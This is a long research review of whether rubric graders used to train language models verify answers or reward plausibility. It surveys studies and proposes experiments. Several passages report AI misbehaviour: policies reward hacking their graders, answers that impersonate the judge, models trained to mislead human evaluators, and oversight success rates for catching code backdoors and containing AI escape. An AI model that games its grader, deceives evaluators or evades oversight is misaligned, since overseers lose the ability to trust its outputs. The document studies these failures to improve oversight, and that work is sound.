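The obvious remedy for too many presence-based criteria is to add negative ones, which Mahmoud and colleagues recommend but didn't test. The closest thing to a test is the use of rubrics written from the certificates, under which any answer with an unsupported claim scored zero. But someone had to research each question to write its certificate, and a developer can't list every false statement a policy might make.

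An easier fix is to tell the generator what to look out for. Qin and colleagues added an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalise overclaiming. On the 45 hard questions, the failure rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it might not survive a correction for three comparisons.

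Rezaei and colleagues update the rubric during training to account for changes in what the policy writes. At each step, o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It lists differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria, and merges duplicates. This adds about eight criteria per prompt. Some target padding, including one that requires an answer to avoid "over-specification and over-enumeration". The process uses no human labels, so the reward partly reflects o3-mini's judgment of which differences matter.

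They justify the method with a bound on the harm that missing criteria can do. Let g be the average update that the true reward would produce and ĝ the one that the rubric produces. Then

‖g − ĝ‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) × Σ |w_missing|

where the square root measures how sharply the policy's probabilities π respond to changes in its parameters, and the sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion that belongs in the rubric shrinks the sum. But the bound assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria and that everything already in the rubric is correct. If o3-mini adds a mistaken criterion, the bound no longer holds.

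Updating the human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval score from 46.4 to 55.0 and the length-adjusted score from 28.0 to 30.4. Most of the extra wins still came with longer answers, but the adjusted score finally rose above the untrained model's. GPQA-Diamond accuracy rose from 36.2% to 38.1%, or about four questions. Comparing answers seems important. When o3-mini received single answers instead of pairs, AlpacaEval reached only 48.1, and adding the same general requirements to every rubric lowered it to 44.4.

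Yang and colleagues use a system called RubricArmor to try to find the gaps in a rubric before training begins. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, and a separate judge confirms that the defect matters. Another model then revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the defective answer now loses points and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The revised rubric added a check for that error.

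The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. Both parts of the attack contributed, since accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model looked for weaknesses without writing out an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

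Yang and colleagues measure a rubric's quality by its agreement with recorded preferences, so a higher score could mean that the rubric had become a better preference model. This is hard to rule out for the chat questions in RM-Bench, where RubricArmor raised accuracy from 64.4% to 68.5%. The gain from 70.6% to 83.3% on JudgeBench's mathematics questions is better evidence that it repaired the rubrics, because the preferred answer to a mathematics question is presumably the correct one.

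## Can a rubric grader check a model that knows more than it does?

RubricArmor can repair a rubric only if its judge recognises a serious defect when it sees one. A policy that knows more than its judges may make mistakes that none of them would recognise. Critics of rubric graders can turn this into a general argument:

1. A grader's verdict on a criterion is reliable only if the grader can tell whether the answer meets it.
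2. Once answers go beyond what experts know, neither the rubric's author nor the grader can check the criteria that matter most.
3. A grader that can't check a criterion gives credit to whatever seems plausible.

If all three are true, the reward measures approval on answers that people can't judge themselves either, which is where they most need oversight.

A reward can be useful even when the grader's verdicts are unreliable, though reliable verdicts do seem to require the ability to check answers. GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, so a grader helps as long as it tends to prefer the better ones. Plausible answers are often correct, and a policy can learn a lot from a grader that rewards plausibility, as Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments with a weak grader showed. The argument is about how far training can go before plausibility stops being a good sign of correctness.

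### Have models already overtaken the physicians?

While building HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians write answers to some of the conversations, and let some of them start from its models' answers. Physicians improved on the answers of models from September 2024, but not on those of models from April 2025. The answers were scored with HealthBench's rubrics, so physicians may have made some of them clearer or safer without earning points. But other physicians had written those rubrics, and the newer models still missed many of the criteria, so physicians could still say what a good answer needed even when others could no longer raise the models' scores by editing their answers.

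In *Editing with AI* (2025), most doctors also made minimal edits to a model's drafts, and much of their effort went into shortening them. The doctors answered 144 patient questions in three ways: writing the answer themselves, editing a model's draft, or telling the model what to change. The small edits could mean the drafts were good or that the doctors trusted them too readily. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered 16 questions alone and then saw a model's answer to each, which made them more accurate but also led them to trust the model too readily.

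Experts know the answers to all of these questions. The studies suggest that experts are adding less to what models write, but this doesn't show that experts can no longer check it.

### Is checking easier than producing?

A grader can check an answer without being able to write it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take years, but multiplying two proposed factors to check them takes an instant. If most criteria were like this, a policy could know far more than its grader and still get accurate verdicts.

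Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared how well models solve problems with how well they check solutions, using competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed solutions as right or wrong. If the solutions came from the same model, a checker that approved all of them would be right about as often as the model solves the problems, so only accuracy above the solve rate would be evidence of checking.

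Many medical claims are harder to check than to produce. A model can write in a second that a drug lowers the risk of death over ten years, but finding out whether this is true takes a ten-year trial.

### When every part passes and the whole fails

Rubrics are supposed to help by splitting one hard judgement into several easy ones. This works only if the rubric is sufficient:

c_1 and c_2 and … and c_k ⇒ the answer is right

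A simple program can check a formal proof written by a far better mathematician, because the theorem is true if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and the last step is the theorem.

Most medical rubrics don't guarantee that an answer is safe when each of its parts passes. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin has a urinary infection. The reply names an antibiotic that works against the infection, gives the standard dose, and correctly says that warfarin should not be stopped suddenly. Each part would pass, but some common antibiotics strengthen warfarin's effect and can cause serious bleeding. The rubric's author could add a criterion about the interaction, but only if they knew about it. Knowing that a rubric is complete may take as much expertise as judging the answer directly.

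Errors also accumulate across steps. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps, and a grader judges each one correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right about 67% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split a question and a model's answer into statements that a web search could confirm. An automated search then labelled each statement as supported, unsupported or irrelevant, and Claude used the labels to choose a final answer. This was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly. The result covers one pipeline built on an older model, but it suggests that confirming many small facts may do little to settle the original question.

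### Can developers give the grader what it doesn't know?

A grader can run code, use a calculator or look up a guideline, and developers can supply documents in advance. With the right material, even non-experts can judge specialised answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two researchers used the official answers and relevant legal documents to rate a model's answers to questions about legislation. The task required no specialised legal expertise, and their ratings agreed closely (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). A model judge wrongly gave credit in 0.9% of all cases, or about 3% of the answers that people considered incorrect, and wrongly denied credit in 10.8% of all cases.

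Documents let a grader check only some things, though. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that explains policies to students, had GPT-5.4 grade answers from 0 to 2 using the passages the chatbot had retrieved. GPT-5.4 and human graders gave similar average scores for whether answers were grounded in the passages (1.67 and 1.63), but GPT-5.4 gave higher scores for correctness (1.44 against 1.24). A grader can use a retrieved passage to check whether an answer is supported, but the passage may be the wrong one for the question. Reference answers have a similar weakness. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that rely on them alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

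Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, built a training method in which the grader sees material that the policy doesn't. GPT-OSS-120B turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, saw only the question, while the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the passage and the rubric. The policy therefore had to answer from what it had learned, but the grader could compare the answer with a source.

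| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, graded with the hidden passages | 26.1% | 71.7% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.5% | 85.4% |

Training against the grader achieved much more than imitating answers based on the same documents, which raised the score on new questions only to 41.8%. But GPT-OSS-20B graded both the training and the test answers, and Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that their result can't rule out reward hacking specific to that grader. The other four tests don't have this problem. On GPQA, the untrained model scored about as well as guessing among four options, and the gain on GPQA-Diamond was 16 more correct answers out of 198.

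All of this comes from one training run, and Bhattarai and colleagues didn't train a policy with the same rubrics but without the passages, so we can't credit the gain to the passages specifically. The policy was also a small, older model, and its grader was probably more capable even without the passage. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a grader with documents can teach a weaker model more than it supports the claim that such a grader can supervise a stronger one.

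The method also requires that someone has already written the documents. Goel and colleagues likewise relied on published papers when they trained a model to write research plans. No such documents exist for a question that no one has answered. A laboratory could make a proposed compound and measure it, or doctors could follow patients for years, and either would give the grader facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer. Collecting such evidence for thousands of training prompts is slow and expensive. A stronger model could write the missing material immediately, but then the grader would be checking the policy against another model's claims, and generated rubrics can already reward conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

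### Can a critic help a weaker judge?

Instead of supplying facts, a developer can have a strong model look for faults and have the weaker grader check its objections. The strong model might point out that reply A never tells the root canal patient to be seen today. The grader can confirm this just by rereading the reply, even if it would have missed the omission on its own.

Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, another copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. A program determined the correct verdict in every case. The last column shows how much adding a critic changed the judge's macro-F1.

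| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Problems solved by stronger model | Problems solved by judge | Change with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
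| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The critic made a significant difference in three pairs, although the 14-point gain on programming shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In those pairs, wrong credit fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while wrong denials stayed about the same. Reducing wrong credit is more useful for training, because a policy learns to exploit it. Rounds of argument after the critic's first message added almost nothing. On programming, replacing the critic with a second model that defended its own solution produced no gain, so the critic's benefit wasn't just due to extra computation.

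Gemini 3 Flash could solve only an eighth of the puzzles but still benefited. Each puzzle includes worked examples, so a judge can test a proposed rule against them without having found the rule.

Success depended on the critic being better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and on the judge checking the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues reviewed correct verdicts by GPT-OSS-20B and found that it did its own checking in 67% to 82% of them when there was only a proposer, but in 16% to 31% when there was also a critic. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs.

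The successful judges came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1 but didn't surpass it, so both would probably miss a mistake that the stronger model can't recognise in its own work. Most of the critics' errors were of this kind, since they approved wrong solutions more often than they objected to right ones. Developers also need problems with known answers to find out whether a critic is better than the judge, and they don't have these when no expert can check the answers. Elasky and colleagues didn't test rubric grading or train a policy on the verdicts.

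### How quickly does oversight fail as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated this with four games in which a "guard" tries to catch or contain an opponent. They gave each model separate Elo ratings, the system used in chess, for each role. If the guard's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, then

P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

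They then fitted lines that relate these ratings to a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Their estimates allow for intermediate overseers, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps with a 70% chance each have a 49% chance overall.

| Game | Estimated success with a 400-point gap in general rating |
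|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden saboteur in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor (a hidden malicious function) in code | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI in a role-played escape | 9.4% |

Success falls further as the gap widens. Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to no oversight, even though it is much higher than the others, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

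These numbers are rough. The backdoor estimate seems to depend on extending the fitted lines, because even the strongest attackers didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest guards in the games Engels and colleagues ran. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Checking a criterion is also a different task from catching an opponent that is trying to hide something.

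One result for debate was encouraging. Stronger judges did better on questions about common misconceptions, while stronger debaters were no more likely to win. But Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally hard, so the better judges may just have known more of the answers. If so, the result gives no reason to expect debate to work on questions the judge can't answer.

### Do evaluators fall back on plausibility?

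People who can't check an answer tend to defer to it. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the constructed language Lojban. They could question a language model that had answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Their accuracy rose to 71%, below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer. Showing them arguments for both options helped when the model was wrong, but not overall.

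The second study gave people much more opportunity to check. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer to each, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. After the research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, as was a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Half of the participants also got research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They scored 73%, while those without the questions scored 74%, perhaps because experts considered only about 40% of the questions likely to help. Ten people who never saw GPT-4's answers also scored 73%.

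Participants could have found evidence against a wrong answer, but when their research confirmed some of its details, they seem to have found the conclusion more convincing. A rubric grader is in a similar position because it always sees the policy's answer before giving a verdict. A rubric's author is better protected from this effect if they finish the criteria before the policy answers.

Earlier research suggested that training could make this worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, but correctness barely changed. In one long-text experiment, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards. For programs, the reward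 came from passing the two simplest unit tests, so that experiment used an incomplete verifier.

The finding is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs made the training setup unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They call their evidence partial, so the question remains open. But Wen and colleagues' figures no longer establish that ordinary preference training teaches models to mislead people.

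A grader could also avoid the fallback by declining to judge criteria it can't assess, as Rao and Callison-Burch's toolkit allows, and a developer could give no credit in those cases. Training would then push the policy to support its claims with something checkable, such as a calculation or a source, or to leave them out. But it would also discourage true claims that the grader can't verify, which are much of what makes a more knowledgeable model useful. The grader would also have to recognise which criteria it can't assess, which is doubtful given how many confident errors different graders shared in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

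### What can a weaker grader still check?

Even an answer that goes beyond what any expert knows contains ordinary claims. Suppose one policy proposes an untried combination of drugs for a patient with a rare immune disease, and another proposes a new battery material. The table lists criteria that a rubric might apply to these proposals.

| Answer | Criterion | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
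| Drug combination | The doses are right for the patient's weight | Dosing rules and arithmetic |
| Drug combination | The cited trial reports the stated result | The trial report |
| Drug combination | The combination works better than standard treatment | A new trial |
| Battery material | The charges in the chemical formula balance | Arithmetic |
| Battery material | The simulation code gives the stated numbers | Running the code |
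| Battery material | The battery keeps its capacity over 1,000 charges | Building and testing it |

A weak grader with the right tools can check four of the six criteria, and a policy's greater knowledge doesn't make those four harder to check. Even a stronger grader would have to predict the other two, though its predictions might be better. The capability-gap argument therefore applies to particular criteria, not to every verdict on a very capable model.

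But those criteria matter more as training continues. Once nearly all of the policy's answers have correct doses and accurate citations, the reward differences GRPO learns from come increasingly from verdicts the grader cannot check. A developer could remove the uncheckable criteria, but then the reward would not depend on whether the treatment or the battery works.

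## Which experiments would settle the question?

To find out what a grader rewards, researchers need to know which answers are right without giving the grader that information. They can do this today in mathematics and code, where answer keys exist and researchers can withhold them during training. In other fields, controlled edits, a panel of experts or later events can replace the key.

### The gold-reward method

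Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) set the pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They chose one large preference model as the "gold" reward, the score they would treat as the truth, and had it pick the better answer in many pairs. Smaller preference models learned from those picks and then supplied the training reward. The training reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

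gain in gold score = d (α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). A high α means the reward is useful early on, and a high β means the policy exploits it quickly. The peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. According to Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the smaller preference models, and larger ones suffered less.

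Researchers now use the method with language-model judges. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies on scores from judges with 1.7 billion parameters and used the much larger GPT-OSS-120B to provide the gold score. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, the gold score fell very low as the training reward rose. When the judges reasoned first, the gold score peaked higher but still declined.

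Neither study can separate checking from approval, because the gold score is itself a model's opinion. An exact answer doesn't have this problem.

### Withhold the exact answer

The most direct experiment would compare training on rubric rewards with training on preference rewards, using problems whose answers are known but hidden from everyone who supplies those rewards. Experts write a rubric for each problem, with criteria such as "applies the discount before adding tax" but no final result. Other experts spend the same number of hours picking the better of two answers to the same problems, and a preference model is trained on their picks. The rubric grader and the preference model start from the same language model. One policy trains on each reward for the same number of steps, and a third trains on the answer key to show how much improvement is possible. A program then scores all three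 policies on new problems.

If rubric graders are verifiers, the rubric policy's final accuracy should be close to that of the policy trained on the answer key. If they are disguised preference models, the rubric policy's accuracy should peak and then decline, much as the preference policy's does. In these invented results, every policy starts at 40% accuracy, and the one trained on the answer key reaches 60%.

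| Invented result | Rubric policy, peak | Rubric policy, end | Preference policy, peak | Preference policy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the verifier view | 57% | 57% | 49% | 42% |
| Favours the preference view | 50% | 43% | 49% | 42% |
| Ambiguous | 55% | 46% | 49% | 42% |

In the ambiguous result, the rubric policy gains 15 points and then loses 9. The grader may have started to credit plausible but wrong working, or it may have applied every criterion correctly while the rubric was incomplete. Training another policy on the same rubrics, with verdicts from experts who have the full solutions, would distinguish these explanations. If that policy's accuracy also fell, the rubric would be at fault.

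With 1,000 test problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A gap of 10 points or more at the end of training would persuade me if it held up over several runs and with more than one grader.

### What withheld answers have shown so far

Several studies from 2026 have run parts of this design. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (Weir, Sanders and colleagues) compared a judge's plain verdict with its verdict after checking a list of common errors. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou) had a model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems, and Wang used separate judges for the same kind of problem.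 *Calibrated Decision Rewards* tested a judge meant to express how sure it is. The table shows true accuracy.

| Study | Judge | Before training | Trained on the judge | Trained on the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Flash Lite | Just under 67% | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | Calibrated judge | 72.2% | 76.8% | About the same |
| Weir and colleagues | Plain verdict | 5.5% | 10.5% | 16.1% |
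| Weir and colleagues | Verdict with rubric | 5.5% | 15.2% | 16.1% |
| Wang | 7B judge, 1.5B policy | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| Wang | 1.5B judge, 1.5B policy | 61% | 43% | 65% |
| Zhou | The policy itself | 20.9% | 20.2% | About 3 points higher |

The figures for Kenton and Weir are the best scores during training, which a developer couldn't identify without the key. The score of Kenton and colleagues' policy fell after its peak while its reward kept rising. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained text that impersonated the judge or another participant. The judge's written checks also shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

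The results differ partly because some models could reason more than others. Wang's judges had to answer yes or no immediately, and Zhou kept the policy from reasoning so that it would make many mistakes. Both setups are therefore harsh tests of what a careful grader could do.

Weir and colleagues come closest to the full design. Their policy trained with a rubric solved about 16 more of the 340 test problems than the policy trained on plain verdicts, and only about 3 fewer than the one trained on the answer key. But they built the rubric from 200 solutions that the key had shown to be wrong, so the rubric contained some information from the key. They also didn't include a preference model for comparison.

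Kenton and colleagues asked their judge to pick the better of two solutions, and the policy exploited these comparisons faster than it exploited verdicts on single solutions. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* similarly reports that judges favoured their own answers much more when comparing two answers than when applying criteria. Asking the same model for a fact rather than a preference therefore seems to make some difference.

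Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the policy learned anything from the judge. In one of Wang's runs, randomly sampled answers became 23 points more accurate within 50 steps, but the policy's most probable answer hardly improved, so training had mostly made the policy more consistent. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* has better evidence of learning, because the share of problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts rose from 85.2% to 88.4%.

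In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained small models in 814 runs to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". A grader's knowledge of the answers corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. Rewarding a model for agreeing with the majority of its own earlier answers worked about as well as using the answer key. The full experiment therefore needs problems on which the key clearly helps and a control policy trained on its own majority answers.

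The experiment also needs separate scores for different kinds of question. One of Yue and Vance's strict judges rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. On questions of this kind outside the training set, the trained model refused 98% of those it had answered correctly before training. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate looked normal.

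### Make the policy stronger than the grader

Suppose researchers repeat that training with increasingly capable policies and several graders. They could fit

log(W / (1 − W)) = a + b(P − G) + cG

where W is the share of unmet criteria that the grader credits after training, P is the policy's ability and G is the grader's. The coefficient b shows how much a stronger policy raises wrong credit when the grader stays the same.

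The verifier view predicts that, on criteria that require only reading or a comparison with a reference answer, the rate of wrong credit will barely change as policies become more capable. The preference view predicts that it will rise even on these criteria, because a stronger policy can write more convincing near misses. If each step up in ability doubled the odds of wrong credit, a rate of 5% would become about 10%, then 17%, then 30%. Growth like this on simple criteria would be strong evidence against the verifier view, while a steady rate for policies far more capable than the grader would be equally strong evidence for it, at least within the range tested.

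The problems must get harder as the policies improve because, as Zhou points out, a judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy by no more than the policy's error rate. The excess was under 9 points when Qwen3-4B could reason and started at 84% accuracy, but over 73 points when it couldn't reason and started at 21%. A stronger policy tested on the same problems could look safer just because it makes fewer mistakes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) adds that training depends mainly on how accurately a reward scores the best answers, so researchers should also report undeserved credit among the highest-scoring answers.

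Mahmoud and colleagues varied the policy's size but used a reference panel in place of true answers. Wang used true answers and tested 12 combinations of policy and judge. Training a 0.5-billion-parameter policy raised the share of wrong answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted from 45% to 99%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the share rose from 16% to 47%.

A larger size advantage over the policy did not always make a judge harder to fool. A judge six times its policy's size was fooled 3.5 times sooner than a more accurate judge five times its policy's size. The experiment needs several graders for this reason, and because *Judging the Judges* found that changing the judge changed the trained policy even when the rubric stayed the same.

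Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved about as many problems as the policy did. None of the judges used a rubric. The study also needs replication, because it is the work of one researcher and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, which ran all the computations.

### Separate truth from plausibility

Reversal tests like those of Bagaria and colleagues change whether an answer meets a criterion, but they don't control how convincing the answer sounds. A better test would vary the two independently.

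The bicarbonate case is a good example because the wrong dose (780 mEq instead of about 150) looks right. Researchers could write four replies, giving each dose once with neat working and once with a clumsy explanation. People who don't know the correct dose would rate how plausible each reply sounds. The grader would then score each reply twice, once against a criterion that names 150 mEq and once against one that asks only for "a safe dose".

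A verifier might credit 90% of clumsy correct replies and 8% of polished wrong ones, while a disguised preference model might credit 45% and 60%. If the grader credited the polished wrong replies more often even when the criterion specified the dose, I don't see how anyone could still call it a verifier. If it did so only when the criterion said "a safe dose", the remedy would be to put the facts in the rubric.

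In Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute the solution still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers that training had produced. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the policy's answer, it accepted 1.2%. The judge could solve most of these problems, so its mistakes came mainly from anchoring on the answer it was grading.

Zhou didn't write correct answers that sounded wrong or give the judge separate criteria to apply. The self-preference study used criteria that a program could check, but didn't vary plausibility. An experiment that did both would need no training and could be done within weeks.

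### Predict the verdicts without the criteria

If a grader rewards answers that sound good, a preference model that never sees the rubric should predict many of its verdicts. Bagaria and colleagues instead predicted verdicts from the criteria without the answers. They also had no independent record of which verdicts were correct.

A high prediction score wouldn't be enough, because good answers meet more criteria and a perfect grader's verdicts would also correlate with preference. The useful measure is what preference adds once we know the truth:

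log-odds of "met" = a_j + b s + c t

Here a_j accounts for how readily the grader passes criterion j, s is the preference score for the whole answer, and t is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if not. A pure check would have a large c and a b of zero, while a pure preference score would have a large b and a c of zero.

Suppose an average answer has a 10% chance of wrongly receiving credit. For an answer preferred by two standard deviations more than average, that chance would be 45% if b is 1 per standard deviation of preference, and 12% if b is 0.1.

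Well-liked answers may also come closer to meeting the criteria they miss, which would raise b even if the grader were not acting as a preference model. To avoid this, researchers could take answers that meet a criterion, delete the required statement from a random half, and recalculate the preference scores. If b were then near zero across several preference models, the result would be hard to reconcile with the preference view. If c were near zero, the criteria would contribute almost nothing beyond their average pass rates.

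### Keep the experts out until the end

Physicians who help build the reward by giving expert advice can't independently judge the result. Cotra (2021) proposed a design, now called sandwiching, that uses a model that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get expert-level work from the model, and the experts only judge the outcome.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), non-experts answered difficult questions with help from an unreliable chat model, and did better than either the model or people working alone. The participants didn't write rubrics, and nobody trained a policy on their judgments.

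To test rubric graders, non-experts would write criteria for medical questions with the help of a model and a search engine, then train a policy by grading its answers against those criteria. The same people would spend an equal amount of time giving preferences to train a second policy. Physicians not involved in the training would compare the two policies' final answers and look for harmful errors.

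The experiment becomes more informative if experts also do each job:

| Who writes the rubric | Who applies it | Invented result: physicians prefer the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | Experts | 70% |
| Experts | Non-experts | 68% |
| Non-experts | Experts | 57% |
| Non-experts | Non-experts | 55% |

These numbers would support the verifier view, because expert rubrics lose little of their value when non-experts apply them. If the figure in the second row were 56% instead, the rubrics would have lost most of their value, as the preference view predicts.

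Gunjal and colleagues found that even a small model could write useful medical rubrics, but another model scored the results. Goel and colleagues used outside experts at the end, but their rubrics came from published papers and so already contained expert knowledge. Neither study shows what non-experts could achieve without expert help.

### Wait for the outcome

Forecasting is the easiest place to check a grader against later events, which don't depend on what anyone found convincing, rather than against experts, who can share the grader's mistakes. A rubric grader can immediately score whether a forecast starts from past frequencies, uses current data and considers opposing evidence. Once the outcome is known, researchers can calculate the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores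 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

One experiment would train three policies, one on rubric scores, another on a preference model and a third on the outcomes of past questions. All three would then forecast events that hadn't happened when training ended, so none could have memorised the results. If the rubric policy's Brier score kept improving while the preference policy only became more persuasive, the rubric would be rewarding something that improves forecasts. If both became more persuasive without forecasting better, the result would count against the rubric reward but not necessarily against the grader, which might have applied useless criteria perfectly.

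Detecting which of two policies forecasts better takes many questions. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one policy predicts 70% while another predicts 60%. The first policy's Brier score is better by an average of only 0.01 per question, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.09. It would take roughly 340 such questions for the average advantage to reach twice its standard error.

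Medical advice is harder to test. People told to seek urgent care will often have worse outcomes because they were sicker to begin with. Researchers would have to assign advice at random, and they could ethically do so only among replies that clinicians considered acceptable. This would exclude the dangerous replies, where a grader's mistakes matter most. Goel and colleagues' research plans might be more practical to test. Experts compared the written plans, but someone could carry out a random sample and see which ones worked.

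### Would the results apply to more capable systems?

The tests of plausibility and preference can show how current graders treat answers whose truth we know. We would have to repeat them for each new grader, and they can't cover claims nobody can yet check. Training with withheld answers has the same limit unless the policy becomes more capable than its grader, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

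Tests with stronger policies and non-expert graders approximate the oversight of superhuman systems more closely, but still imperfectly. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, whereas people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in other ways. A fitted curve could also miss a sudden change beyond the range tested. Of the evidence considered here, only later outcomes would still be usable if no expert could judge the answer, and they may arrive too slowly to prevent harm.

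Success in mathematics might not carry over to advice either. A mathematics grader can solve the problem itself and compare results, which is how Zhou nearly eliminated wrong credit. Two good replies to the root canal patient could differ in most of their wording and some of their recommendations, so the grader has no single result to compare them with. Advice can also fail by omitting a warning or burying it in text, which a score for the final answer doesn't measure. Kenton and colleagues also expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to tell from sound ones when a question has no objective answer.

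Graders that fail in mathematics might not fail on advice, because many advice criteria are easier to check than a competition problem is to solve. A grader that can't find an error in a proof may still correctly check whether a reply includes advice to visit a dentist today.

Tax advice and drug dosing would be useful intermediate cases between mathematics and medical advice. The replies are ordinary prose that can vary in tone, padding and omissions, but researchers can check many of the claims with a calculator or an official database. I would run the withheld-answer experiment on these cases before using results from mathematics to draw conclusions about medical advice.
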